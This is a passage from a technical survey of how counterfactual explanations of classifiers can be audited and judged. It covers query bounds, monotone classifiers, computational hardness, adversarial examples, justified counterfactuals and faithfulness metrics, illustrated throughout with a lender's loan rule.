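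Strong validity also takes many queries to check. To prove it for an income of 42, someone who doesn't know the rule would have to try all 101 debts in all 26 postcodes, because the lender might refuse any combination left out. This gives the 2,626 queries in the table of claims.

### Why every closer input needs a query

The same reasoning applies to minimality. Take a classifier with *d* yes/no features, and let the distance between two inputs be the number of features on which they differ. Suppose x′ is a valid counterfactual at distance *k* from x, and an auditor who knows only the classifier's answers to queries wants to prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

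Suppose the auditor declares x′ minimal without having queried some closer input z. Now imagine a second classifier that agrees with the real one everywhere except at z, where it gives the other class. It would have answered every one of the auditor's queries in the same way. The auditor would therefore have chosen the same queries and declared x′ minimal again, but this time wrongly, because z is a closer counterfactual. To rule this out, the auditor has to query every closer input. Counting x itself, their number is

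$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{d}{i}.$$

With 20 binary features and a nearest counterfactual at distance 3, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 inputs at smaller distances. With 100 features and distance 4, there are 166,751. Someone with the classifier on their own computer can easily run it that many times, but a customer who pays for each query may not be able to afford it. With 100 features and distance 10, there are about 2.1 trillion, and querying them all at one per second would take more than 66,000 years.

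Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help, because the two classifiers give the same answers until the auditor queries z. Choosing them at random doesn't help much either. If a random procedure queries 90% of the closer inputs, at least one of them has at least a 10% chance of being missed, and an exception could be there. Seeing scores as well as classes doesn't help in general either, since the score at z could also be an exception.

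The argument allows for extremely odd classifiers. An applicant may reasonably doubt that a lender would refuse everyone like her except those who give one particular combination of answers. But her doubt rests on a belief about how lenders build classifiers, and the queries cannot justify that belief. A proof of minimality that uses fewer queries must state such a belief as an assumption.

With a modest assumption, one query that returns a score can sometimes prove what the classifier decides for many inputs. Suppose the auditor knows that within postcode B the lender approves only people with scores of at least 40, and that the score changes by at most 1 for each thousand of income or debt. From the applicant's score of 36, the auditor can conclude that the lender would refuse anyone in postcode B whose income and debt differ from hers by less than 4 thousand in total.

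### Classifiers in which improvements never hurt

A more common assumption is that the classifier is monotone, meaning that each feature has a direction in which a change can never turn an approval into a refusal. The lender's rule is monotone for people in postcode B, and the directions are more income and less debt. An auditor who knows this can prove that 42 is minimal with two queries instead of 12. The auditor tries an income of 41 with a debt of 4, and an income of 39 with a debt of 3, and the lender refuses both. Each of the other ten closer inputs has no more income and no less debt than one of these two, so the lender must refuse those as well.

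Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, worked out how many queries this assumption can save. They count distance as the number of changed features, and their results depend on the classifier's sensitivity. The sensitivity at an input is the number of features that could each change the class alone. For the refused applicant it is 2, because changing income or postcode would be enough but changing debt would not. The sensitivity of the whole classifier, written S, is the highest sensitivity at any input. For this lender it is 3, because someone in postcode B with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 could get the loan by changing any one of the three features.

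A lender's form with 100 yes/no questions can show how their algorithm works. The lender looks only at whether the applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least two of the three. The auditor knows that a "yes" never counts against an applicant, but doesn't know which questions matter. The applicant has answered "no" to every question.

1. It looks for a certificate, which is a small set of features whose values can settle the decision whatever the other answers are. A job and savings form one. Binary search is one way to find it. The auditor answers "yes" to the first 50 questions and "no" to the rest, then moves the dividing point up or down depending on the result. About seven queries find the answer that tips the decision. The auditor keeps that "yes" and searches again for the other feature.
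2. It uses the certificate's features as the first questions in a decision tree that reproduces the classifier. Along each branch, it tests whether the decision is already settled by setting all the remaining answers to "yes" and then to "no". If both give the same class, so does everything in between, because the classifier is monotone. Otherwise it finds a certificate for the remaining features and continues.
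3. It walks through the tree with a budget of one change. Following the applicant's own answer is free, and following the opposite answer uses up one change. It stops along a branch when the class has flipped, when the decision is settled, or when it has no budget left for another change.
4. If it has found no counterfactual, it increases the budget by one and walks through the tree again.

When the walk is limited to one change, it finds nothing. With two changes allowed, it finds all three pairs: job and savings, job and guarantor, and savings and guarantor. This takes fewer than 100 queries, compared with 5,050 for trying each change alone and each pair. It takes fewer queries because the algorithm builds only the parts of the tree that it visits.

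The failed walk with a budget of one also proves minimality. Any input with the applicant's answers to every question on her path through the tree reaches the same end point and gets the same class. A counterfactual with a single change must therefore change one of those answers, and the algorithm has tried changing each of them. The same reasoning applies at each larger budget.

In general, if the nearest counterfactual is at distance Δ, the algorithm needs about

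$$S^{O(\Delta)}\cdot\log d$$

queries, where the O hides a constant. Trying all changes in order of distance takes $d^{O(\Delta)}$. The difference is large when a classifier has many features but few of them matter for any one person. In the example, *d* is 100 and S is only 2. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. They take a classifier that depends on only S of the features and secretly choose Δ of these at random. The classifier approves anyone with more than Δ of the S features, and anyone with exactly the chosen Δ. It is monotone, and for someone who has none of the features, the nearest counterfactual is the chosen set. Querying a wrong set of Δ features rules out only that set. With S = 20 and Δ = 3 there are 1,140 possible sets, so even a randomised algorithm needs at least 569 queries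 for an even chance of finding the right one. The log *d* term is unavoidable too. If a single unknown feature out of 100 determines the decision, each yes/no answer can at best halve the candidates, so finding the feature with certainty takes seven queries.

The number of queries also depends on the search method. Many programs look for counterfactuals by changing one feature at a time, starting from x or from an input they have already tried. Blanc and colleagues show that any such search needs a number of queries proportional to *d*, even when one feature determines the classifier's output. Binary search avoids this by changing dozens of features at once, but the resulting inputs may look nothing like a real applicant.

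If the inputs are not yes/no answers, the algorithm reduces each feature to a choice between its current value and its most extreme value in the relevant direction. It then returns every set of features that yields a nearest counterfactual. For the lender with the postcode rule, it returns income alone and postcode alone. The applicant learns much more from this than from the single counterfactual about income, because she can see that a different address could also have changed the decision.

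But the auditor would first have to know that postcode A ranks above the others, which is most of what she was trying to discover. She also cannot confirm that a classifier is monotone with only a few queries. Even if every query so far has returned a refusal, an approval at an untried input could violate monotonicity. She needs another basis for the assumption, such as the lender's documentation or a type of model that is monotone by design.

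### What random samples can show

An auditor who cannot query every closer input can query a random sample of them. This can show that closer counterfactuals are rare, but it cannot prove that none exist. If a share *p* of the closer inputs would flip the decision, then *m* independent draws produce no flip with probability $(1-p)^m$. This probability falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*m*. After 300 draws without a flip, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the closer inputs would flip the decision.

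For minimality, a 1% limit can still allow many closer counterfactuals: more than 1,600 in the case with 100 features and distance 4. If there were exactly one, 300 draws would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding it. To lower the limit to a single input, the auditor would need about 500,000 draws, three times as many queries as checking every closer input once.

The result also depends on where the sample comes from. If the auditor samples from the lender's customers, and one in a thousand lives in postcode A, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 includes nobody from there and so contains no evidence of the postcode rule.

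Dasgupta and colleagues use sampling to estimate consistency and sufficiency, which measure how often cases that share an explanation also share a class. For consistency, they draw *n* cases and collect the classifier's decision and the explanation for each. For every case, they compute the fraction of other cases with the same explanation that also have the same class, then average these fractions. A case whose explanation appears only once counts as zero because there is nothing to compare it with. The estimator for sufficiency is the same, except that it compares each case with all the others to which its explanation applies.

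They prove that the mean squared error is at most ε if

$$n\ \ge\ |\mathrm{range}(e)|\cdot\frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon},$$

where |range(e)| is the number of different explanations the system can give. For a typical error of 0.1, ε is 0.01. A system with two explanations then needs about 13,700 cases, and one with 2,048 needs about 14 million. The bound is cautious. In an experiment with a decision tree that had 2,048 end points, each with its own explanation, 4,300 cases were enough to bring the estimate to 0.9, when the true value was 1.

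Consistency is hard to estimate from a sample of counterfactuals because almost every applicant gets a different one. In a test on census records, every counterfactual in the sample was unique, so the estimated consistency was 0, even though valid counterfactuals have a consistency of 1 by construction when there are two classes. When Dasgupta and colleagues kept only the direction of each change, such as "more income", 4% of the explanations were unique and the estimate rose to 0.91. That figure describes the simplified explanations, which tell an applicant less than the original counterfactuals.

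Sometimes no finite random sample is large enough to estimate an explanation system's consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine an infinite collection of cases, half in each class, and two explanation systems. The first system gives every case its own explanation, so no two cases with the same explanation differ in class, and it scores 1 on both measures. The second system pairs each case with one from the opposite class and gives both the same explanation, so it scores 0.5. A finite random sample has zero probability of containing both members of a pair, so each explanation appears only once and the two systems can't be told apart.

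An auditor who samples decisions can assess a system only if its explanations repeat. Explanations that apply to many people, such as "your score is below 40", are therefore easier to audit this way than those tailored to each applicant. For tailored counterfactuals, the auditor has to check individual claims directly or rely on knowledge of how the system produces the counterfactuals.

### Proving minimality from the inside

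Someone with full access to the classifier can prove minimality without running it, as the lender's rule shows. If the applicant's income changes by *a* and her debt by *b*, she needs *a* − *b*/2 to be at least 4 to get the loan in postcode B. With deviations of 8 and 4, an input in postcode B is closer than the one with an income of 42 only if |*a*| + 2|*b*| is less than 4. Since *a* − *b*/2 never exceeds |*a*| + 2|*b*|, no input satisfies both conditions. Any input in postcode A is further away than the one with an income of 42. The proof covers fractions of a pound as well as whole thousands, so it rules out infinitely many inputs.

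Solvers do the same thing for larger classifiers. A program translates the classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints, adds the constraints that the input must be closer than x′ and have the other class, and runs the solver. If the solver proves that no such input exists, x′ is minimal. The proof doesn't assume monotonicity, because the constraints describe this particular classifier.

Amgoud and Cooper study classifiers written as logical formulas with yes/no features, where the difficulty is computing time. Checking weak validity takes time proportional to the number of features. Checking strong validity or minimality is co-NP-complete, so a single counterexample can quickly show that a claim is false, but no known method always proves a true claim quickly. The same asymmetry exists with queries, but someone who can read the formula may find a shortcut.

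How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual depends on the type of model. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For a single decision tree or a perceptron (a weighted sum with a threshold), an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the model. For neural networks with ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete. Combining several models also makes the problem hard, as with a group of perceptrons that decide together.

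Artelt and colleagues also list monotone classifiers as easy. This does not contradict the lower bound that Blanc and colleagues proved, which applies to the harder problem of finding the smallest set of changes that flips the class. The easy problem is finding a set from which no change can be dropped. An algorithm can do this quickly by removing changes one at a time for as long as the class stays flipped.

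Artelt and colleagues prove that even a nearly minimal counterfactual is hard to find, at least when the task is to minimise the sum of a penalty for missing the target score and a weighted distance. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees or nearest-neighbour models can guarantee a total within even an exponential factor of the best one. This result implies little about distance, because when the weight on distance is tiny, almost all of the total comes from missing the target. An algorithm with such a guarantee would therefore reveal whether the target score was reachable at all, which is already a hard problem. An earlier result that they cite does concern distance. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within roughly ln *n* times the minimum distance for ReLU networks with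 *n* neurons.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular lender's network is hard to analyse. They also mostly assume yes/no or categorical features. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored, so it is unclear how close popular gradient-based methods come to the nearest counterfactual.

Unlike the limits on queries, the limits on computation that follow from NP-hardness also depend on P differing from NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. If P equals NP, someone with the lender's code could certify minimality in polynomial time. An auditor who has only the classifier's answers would still need all 211 queries in the earlier example, however fast her computer is.

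Some stronger claims about computing time have already lost their support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers used it to argue that other problems must take nearly exponential time, which is more than NP-hardness alone implies. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by solving 3-SAT with *n* variables in time

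$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. This refutes the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial, so the NP-hardness results for counterfactuals are unaffected. For bounds that relied on the hypothesis, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new basis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. It rules out only algorithms whose exponent is at most $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed ε above zero, which the new algorithms don't achieve. The paper shows that many of the old bounds still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

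The refutation makes no practical difference to the solvers that certify counterfactuals. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type give no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

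## Whether a changed decision reveals a reason or a quirk of the classifier

A counterfactual may exist only because of an accident of training, even when a solver proves that it is the nearest valid one. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a classifier trained on its past decisions. The new classifier agrees with the old rule, except that in postcode B it also approves anyone with an income from 39 to 39.5 and a debt from 3 to 5. Nobody in the training data had those figures, and the training algorithm happened to fill the gap with approvals. With deviations of 8 for income and 4 for debt, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is now an income of 39. One query confirms that she would get the loan at that income, but the counterfactual would mislead her, because the lender would still refuse her at 40 or 41.

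Image classifiers have this problem in an extreme form. An invisible change to a photograph's pixels can change its predicted class, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Some adversarial examples involve visible changes, such as Freiesleben's handwritten 0 that a classifier labels a 5 once random dots surround it.

### One search with two kinds of result

The same optimisation problem can produce counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, since both require an input close to x with a different class. Wachter and colleagues therefore described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", although they thought these relied on unsuitable distance measures and often described impossible situations. Freiesleben doesn't accept either point as a way to define the difference. An attacker may want realistic inputs because they attract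 less attention, and someone who asks for an explanation may want to learn how to deceive the system.

He argues instead from a perfect classifier, one that is right about every image that has a right answer. A search can still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which is a counterfactual. But there are no adversarial examples, because nothing fools this classifier. He defines a counterfactual in the usual way, as the nearest input with a different class. An adversarial input only has to lie within some distance ε of x, but the classifier must get it wrong:

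$$d(x,x')<\epsilon,\qquad f(x')\neq f(x),\qquad f(x')\neq y_{\text{true}}(x')$$

Here y_true(x′) is the class that an expert would give x′. Freiesleben considers the requirement of error more important than the difference in closeness. Closeness matters for explanations because a more distant input can include changes that don't affect the decision, like the first name in the example about Alice. Attackers can tolerate some extra distance, and may even want it, because other models more reliably misclassify adversarial examples that are further past the boundary.

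His account also explains why searches on images mostly find errors. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and real examples of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another class is therefore probably one that the training data didn't cover. Tables of incomes and debts have fewer features with simpler relationships, so classifiers extrapolate better on them. A better distance measure might reduce the problem for images, but Freiesleben doubts that it would be a complete solution. Many adversarial images look the same as the originals, so any measure that matches human judgement would still count them as close.

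Freiesleben defines adversarial examples by error, but *Counterfactual Training* (2026) defines them by how small the change is, and trains a classifier on slightly altered inputs taken from its own counterfactual searches. Under Freiesleben's definition, the applicant's counterfactual is adversarial if the lender's old rule is the standard, because she would score only 37 and approving her at 39 would be an error. Someone who sees only the classifier's answers has no such standard for judging whether the approval is an error.

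### Counterfactuals connected to real examples

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, judge counterfactuals against the training data. They worry about explanations that rest on an artefact of the classifier, such as when a physician's diagnostic tool explains a prediction without any basis in existing medical cases. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the classifier assigns the same class to every point on the path.

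The income of 42 meets this condition if the training data include the approved customer with an income of 43 and a debt of 6. The score is exactly 40 all along the straight line between the two, so the lender approves every point on it. The income of 39 does not meet the condition, because every path from it to a real customer in postcode B crosses a region of refusals.

A program cannot run the classifier at every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points, each less than ε from the next. Their procedure then looks for unjustified regions around an input x:

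1. It finds the nearest training example that has a different class from x and that the classifier gets right. The distance to this example sets the radius of a ball around x.
2. It draws many random points from the ball, runs the classifier on each and keeps those in the example's class.
3. It links points that are less than ε apart, which sorts them into clusters. It sets ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. Points in the same cluster as the training example are justified.
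4. The other clusters may connect to reality outside the ball. The procedure therefore moves on to the next nearest correct example, samples the shell between the two distances and links the new points to the old clusters.
5. It repeats this until every cluster has either reached a real example or stopped growing. Any cluster that has not reached one is unjustified.

An input is at risk if the procedure finds at least one unjustified point in the original ball. The size of the risk is the share of other-class points in that ball that are unjustified.

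Laugel and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset and ran the procedure on the remaining cases. Most of their classifiers were random forests, each combining the votes of 200 decision trees. They also trained a support vector classifier, which draws a smooth boundary, on the Boston housing data. In a second experiment, they took only the inputs with a risk of at least 25% and checked what three search methods returned for them. HCLS looks within a distance limit for the input most likely to belong to the other class, Growing Spheres looks for the nearest input in that class, and LORE changes as few features as possible.

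| Data and classifier | Inputs at risk | Average risk | Justified: HCLS | Justified: Growing Spheres | Justified: LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

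Unjustified regions were common, but the search methods ended up in them less often than the risk suggests. For these inputs, a random point of the other class from the ball would be a justified counterfactual at most 75% of the time, and every method did better than that on the housing and reoffending data. The lowest figures come from the iris data, where the reported risks are inconsistent. A single flower with a risk of 25% would raise the average for a test set of a few dozen flowers well above 0.05%, so the printed average may be a fraction instead of a percentage.

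A follow-up study, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), found that the choice of training algorithm strongly affects the risk of an unjustified counterfactual, and that search methods can reduce this risk by giving explanations that are less local. For the applicant, the search would skip 39 and return 42, which is justified but no longer the nearest counterfactual.

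Being connected to real examples is different from being close to them. An income of 39 is close to many customers but not connected to any approved customer. An income of ten million is connected to approved customers but far from all of them. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper, therefore measures the two separately. For closeness, it divides the counterfactual's distance from the nearest correctly classified example of its class by that example's distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, the Growing Spheres counterfactual scored 0.82 and the HCLS counterfactual scored 12.98, so the HCLS counterfactual was far from any real flower of its class. With another classifier trained on the same flowers, 17.8% of counterfactuals were not connected to any real example.

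Justification doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation either. A classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example never has unjustified regions. A point's nearest example stays the nearest all along the straight line between them, so the class never changes on the way. But if a clerk recorded a refusal as an approval, this classifier would approve everyone closest to that record, and a counterfactual there would count as justified. Laugel and colleagues report that, in their ongoing experiments, adversarial examples seemed to satisfy the definition of justification. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a path may run from an altered photograph of a cat to a real photograph of a dog without leaving the class "dog", even though the altered photograph still looks like a cat.

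### The data an outsider lacks

The procedure needs many queries, so only people who can run the classifier can use it. It also needs the training examples and their correct labels, which the owner of a black box rarely shares. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that these data are not always available, but see no way to do without them for now.

An auditor could use labelled cases of her own, but the result could be wrong in either direction. A region may look unjustified only because her sample lacks a customer who was in the lender's data. It may also look justified because her sample includes a customer the lender never saw, whom the classifier labels correctly by luck. If the correct label depends on whether someone repays a loan, nobody knows the label for a person who never got one.

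Even with the right data, a chain of sampled points is weaker evidence than a continuous path. A thin strip of refusals could run between two approved points that are less than ε apart, so a chain doesn't prove that a counterfactual is justified. The sample may also miss a narrow corridor of approvals, so the lack of a chain doesn't prove that the counterfactual is unjustified. More samples make both errors less likely, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size.

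### When the quirk is how the classifier decides

A serious objection to filtering out strange counterfactuals is that an explanation should describe the classifier, including its mistakes. The lender's new classifier does approve people with an income of 39, so an explanation that leaves this out is less faithful to the classifier, however sensible it sounds.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) support this objection with experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the class well but are invisible to people, and that a small change to the pixels can reverse these patterns. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the class, so the classifier uses these as readily as ears or tails. On this view, many adversarial examples change something the classifier normally relies on to get the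 right answer.

To test this, they chose a new class at random for each image in a standard training set. They altered the pixels slightly so that an existing classifier assigned the image to the new class, then changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it achieved good accuracy on ordinary images with their correct labels. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the new classifier must have learned from the invisible alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered images.

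Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations designed to make sense to people can hide features the classifier depends on. If so, the remedy is to train classifiers that use features people can recognise, because no explanation can be both readable and faithful when the classifier uses features they can't. They don't claim that every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern, and they cite work that constructed some that don't. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes the middle position that some of the patterns look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with ones people would recognise, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset.

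An explanation can be faithful to the classifier at one point, to the classifier's behaviour over a wider region, or to the data behind it, and the dispute is easier to follow when these are kept separate. The counterfactual with an income of 39 is faithful to the classifier at that point, but it misrepresents how the lender treats people with similar incomes, and nothing in the training data supports it. Ilyas and colleagues found invisible patterns that the classifier learned from the data and uses on many images. A counterfactual that changes one of these patterns is faithful in all three senses, even though nobody can interpret the change.

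The objection is therefore strongest against methods that remove whatever looks odd to people, and weaker against leaving out a pocket that affects almost nobody. Still, an engineer who has to repair the classifier needs to know about the pocket, and so might an applicant with an income of 41 who wants to contest a refusal. The explanation "An income of 42 would have been enough, and so, apparently by accident, would 39" is more faithful than either half alone.

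### Faithfulness as stability and direction

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, aim for faithfulness to the classifier's wider behaviour, which they call "fidelity". The change from x to x′ must be plausible in practice, and the classifier must respond to it strongly, in a way that represents how its output varies more generally. Keeping x′ realistic doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier's output can also fluctuate for no good reason among realistic images.

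This definition includes quirks that influence many of the classifier's decisions and excludes those that affect only a small region. If a classifier recognises an object mainly from its background, for example, Bender and colleagues want the counterfactual to change the background. They would rather have an ugly image that correctly shows the features the classifier used than a beautiful one that doesn't.

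Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, state the definition more exactly. A counterfactual x′ is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- It is a realistic input.
- All realistic inputs within a small radius of x′ also have the new class.
- The change follows the direction *w* in which the classifier's output mainly varies near the boundary, so that |cos(x − x′, *w*)| is close to 1.

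Suppose the radius for the refused applicant is 1, in thousands. The income of 39 fails the second condition because the classifier refuses most of the people around her new position. An income of 42 also fails because it lies exactly on the boundary, so the lender would refuse her with slightly less income or slightly more debt. Every nearest counterfactual has this problem when the features are continuous, since any valid input slightly closer to x would have been the nearest one instead. Stability therefore conflicts with minimality. An income of 43.2 is stable, but it is more than she needs.

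Measuring faithfulness by direction also makes it depend on the choice of units. Because the score is income minus half of debt, *w* points along (1, −0.5). Changing only her income gives a cosine of about 0.89 with *w*, whereas a perfectly aligned change would raise her income to 41.2 and cut her debt to 2.4. Dividing each feature by its deviation first, as the distance does, raises the cosine for the income-only change to 0.97. A move to another postcode has no direction until someone decides how to turn postcodes into numbers.

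### Searching on a smoother copy

Nobody can check these conditions directly for images, because no exact description of all realistic images exists. The 2025 paper instead proposes the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), a method that tends to satisfy the conditions.

The lender's pocket shows why smoothing could help. Suppose we replace the decision at each income with the share of approvals within 1 thousand on either side. In the middle of the pocket, the share is only 25%, because the pocket is 0.5 thousand wide and the window is 2 thousand wide. The share is 50% at an income of 42 and reaches 100% by 43. A search that follows the smoothed values is much less likely to stop at 39.

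Averaging over all the neighbours of an image would take far too many queries, so SCE trains a second neural network to imitate the classifier. The training images include blends of two images and adversarially altered ones, the labels are less extreme than usual, and the network is built from smoother functions. This makes the copy less likely to reproduce abrupt local changes. SCE then follows the copy's gradient, passing it through a diffusion model (a generator that makes images by removing noise step by step) to suppress unrealistic changes. After each step, it restores parts of the original image that need not change. To find a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes used in the first.

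SCE checks the original classifier after every step and stops when the decision flips, so its results are valid for the original and not only for the copy. But this also limits what smoothing can achieve, because the copy determines only the direction of the search. If a search from 38 towards 42 happened to land on 39.2, it would stop inside the pocket.

To measure whether flips are stable, Bender and colleagues train yet another copy of the classifier, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip the decision of this new copy:

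$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

They compared SCE with three other methods that use diffusion models. Two of the tasks used ordinary photographs of faces. In the others, they introduced a misleading cue by correlating a copyright tag with smiling, the brightness of a background with the brightness of a square, and the hospital that supplied a tissue sample with the presence of a tumour. The table gives the non-adversarial rate in percent and, in brackets, the share of images for which each method flipped the classifier's decision.

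| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98 (99) | 91 (100) | 78 (100) | 93 (81) |
| Blond hair | 80 (51) | 64 (92) | 52 (75) | 98 (91) |
| Smiling, with tag | 56 (34) | 12 (89) | 15 (58) | 100 (94) |
| Smiling, with tag, different network | 55 (59) | 16 (90) | 11 (75) | 64 (67) |
| Brightness of a square | 100 (3) | 28 (32) | 37 (24) | 96 (100) |
| Tumour | 29 (57) | 45 (93) | 60 (78) | 100 (53) |

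SCE had the highest rate on four tasks. On the squares, only ACE did better, with a perfect rate on the 3% of images it could flip. SCE's advantage is large, but the measure suits it particularly well, because SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test measures whether the result also works on another.

A second measure, the dominant rate, doesn't have this weakness. It compares how often counterfactuals change the classifier's main feature with how often that feature determines the decision. On the squares, the classifier had learned to rely on the background instead of the square. SCE scored 104%, where 100% is a perfect match, while ACE scored 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. The other methods mostly changed the less important feature. This is good evidence that SCE can expose a broad quirk, at least in simple images where the researchers know what the classifier uses. For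 smiling with a tag, FastDiME scored 87%, slightly higher than SCE's 82%.

Bender and colleagues also removed one component of SCE at a time and repeated the test on the squares. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96% to 41%. Without the smooth copy, SCE flipped only 2% of the images, and half of those flips were non-adversarial. Smoothing was essential for finding counterfactuals on this task, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it makes them more faithful, because so few images flipped without it.

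### Flips that survive retraining

The non-adversarial rate is calculated only over successful flips, so a method can score well by flipping only the easy cases. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) extends the approach to graphs, such as molecules, and adds a non-adversarial flip rate, which divides by all attempts. On a dataset where the classifier has to detect benzene rings, an earlier method called D4Explainer had a non-adversarial rate of 100% but flipped only 29% of the molecules, so its non-adversarial flip rate was 29%. The paper's own method had a non-adversarial rate of 97% and flipped 89%, which gave it a non-adversarial flip rate of 86%.

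Molecular data also allow an independent check, because software can test whether an edited graph obeys the rules of chemical bonding. CF², which can only delete bonds, had a non-adversarial rate of 97% on the benzene data, yet none of its counterfactuals passed the chemical check. A classifier and its retrained copy can therefore agree on a changed decision even when the edited molecule cannot exist.

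This may be because, as Ilyas and colleagues found, two classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn the same invisible patterns, so an adversarial change made for one often fools the other. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass their test. They found signs of this in SCE's results. On their new blond-hair benchmark, SCE's non-adversarial rate was 96.5%, but it often flipped the decision by painting masks and textures onto faces. They now give more weight to how well the counterfactuals help repair a classifier, and they call the other measures necessary but not sufficient.

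Their benchmark also shows that following the boundary's direction can make an explanation harder to understand. When a classifier associates blond hair with women, a method called DAE, which moves straight across the boundary, changes hair colour, makeup and apparent gender at once. Their new method, DiDAE, changes one of these at a time. Its counterfactuals are easier to understand, but each follows only part of the direction that their third condition requires.

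The opposite error is also possible, because a flip that fails on the copy may still be a true and important fact about the original. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) replaced only the simple classifier on top of a model and kept the part that turns inputs into numerical representations. The counterfactuals changed even though accuracy hardly did. Classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ in what would change their decisions, and the non-adversarial rate discards some of these differences as noise.

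Researchers could learn more about a particular classifier from this test by adding a comparison group. The copies are trained on the classifier's outputs, whereas the comparison group would be trained from scratch on the original labels. If a flip works on the copies but not on the comparison group, it is probably a stable feature of this classifier. If it works on both, it reflects something most classifiers would learn from those data, although it is still true of this one. The lender's postcode rule would appear in both groups, because the past decisions contain it. The pocket at 39 would probably appear in neither, even though it is more distinctive of this classifier than anything else the applicant could learn about it.

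## Whether realistic counterfactuals describe the classifier or the data

Accepting only realistic inputs can help avoid counterfactuals that rest on quirks, but a method can make its results realistic without using any more information about the classifier. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues illustrate this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* with a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, with more than 90% test accuracy. They used three methods to turn a picture of a 9 into a 7. The network labelled all three results as 7 with high probability, but the pictures look nothing alike.

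The method of Wachter and colleagues, which penalises distance, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs the classifier is confident about, returned something that looks like an adversarial example. The third method, REVISE, returned a believable 7. All three are valid, so validity cannot show which one best explains the network. The appearance of the believable 7, which most people would pick, depends on a second model as well as the network.

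### What the generator contributes

REVISE comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generator with two parts. An encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder G turns codes back into inputs. Joshi and colleagues train the autoencoder on the same cases as the classifier. REVISE encodes the original input, then adjusts the code z by gradient descent to minimise

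$$\ell\big(f(G(z)),\,y^+\big)+\lambda\,c\big(x,\,G(z)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the desired class. This is Wachter and colleagues' trade-off between loss and distance, applied to the decoded input. REVISE stops when the classifier gives the decoded input the desired class. Despite the "black-box" in the paper's title, the search needs the classifier's gradients.

The decoder has learned to generate digits, so almost everything it returns looks like a digit. If the network recognised a 7 from a single dark pixel, REVISE would probably still return a complete 7 that included this pixel. The picture would not show which strokes the classification depended on and which the decoder added.

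The same thing can happen with a loan. If most of the lender's customers in postcode A earn about 70, a generator trained on those customers will tend to raise the applicant's income whenever it changes her postcode to A. The resulting explanation, "With an income of 70 and an address in postcode A, you would have been approved", is valid and realistic, but it doesn't show that either change alone would have been enough.

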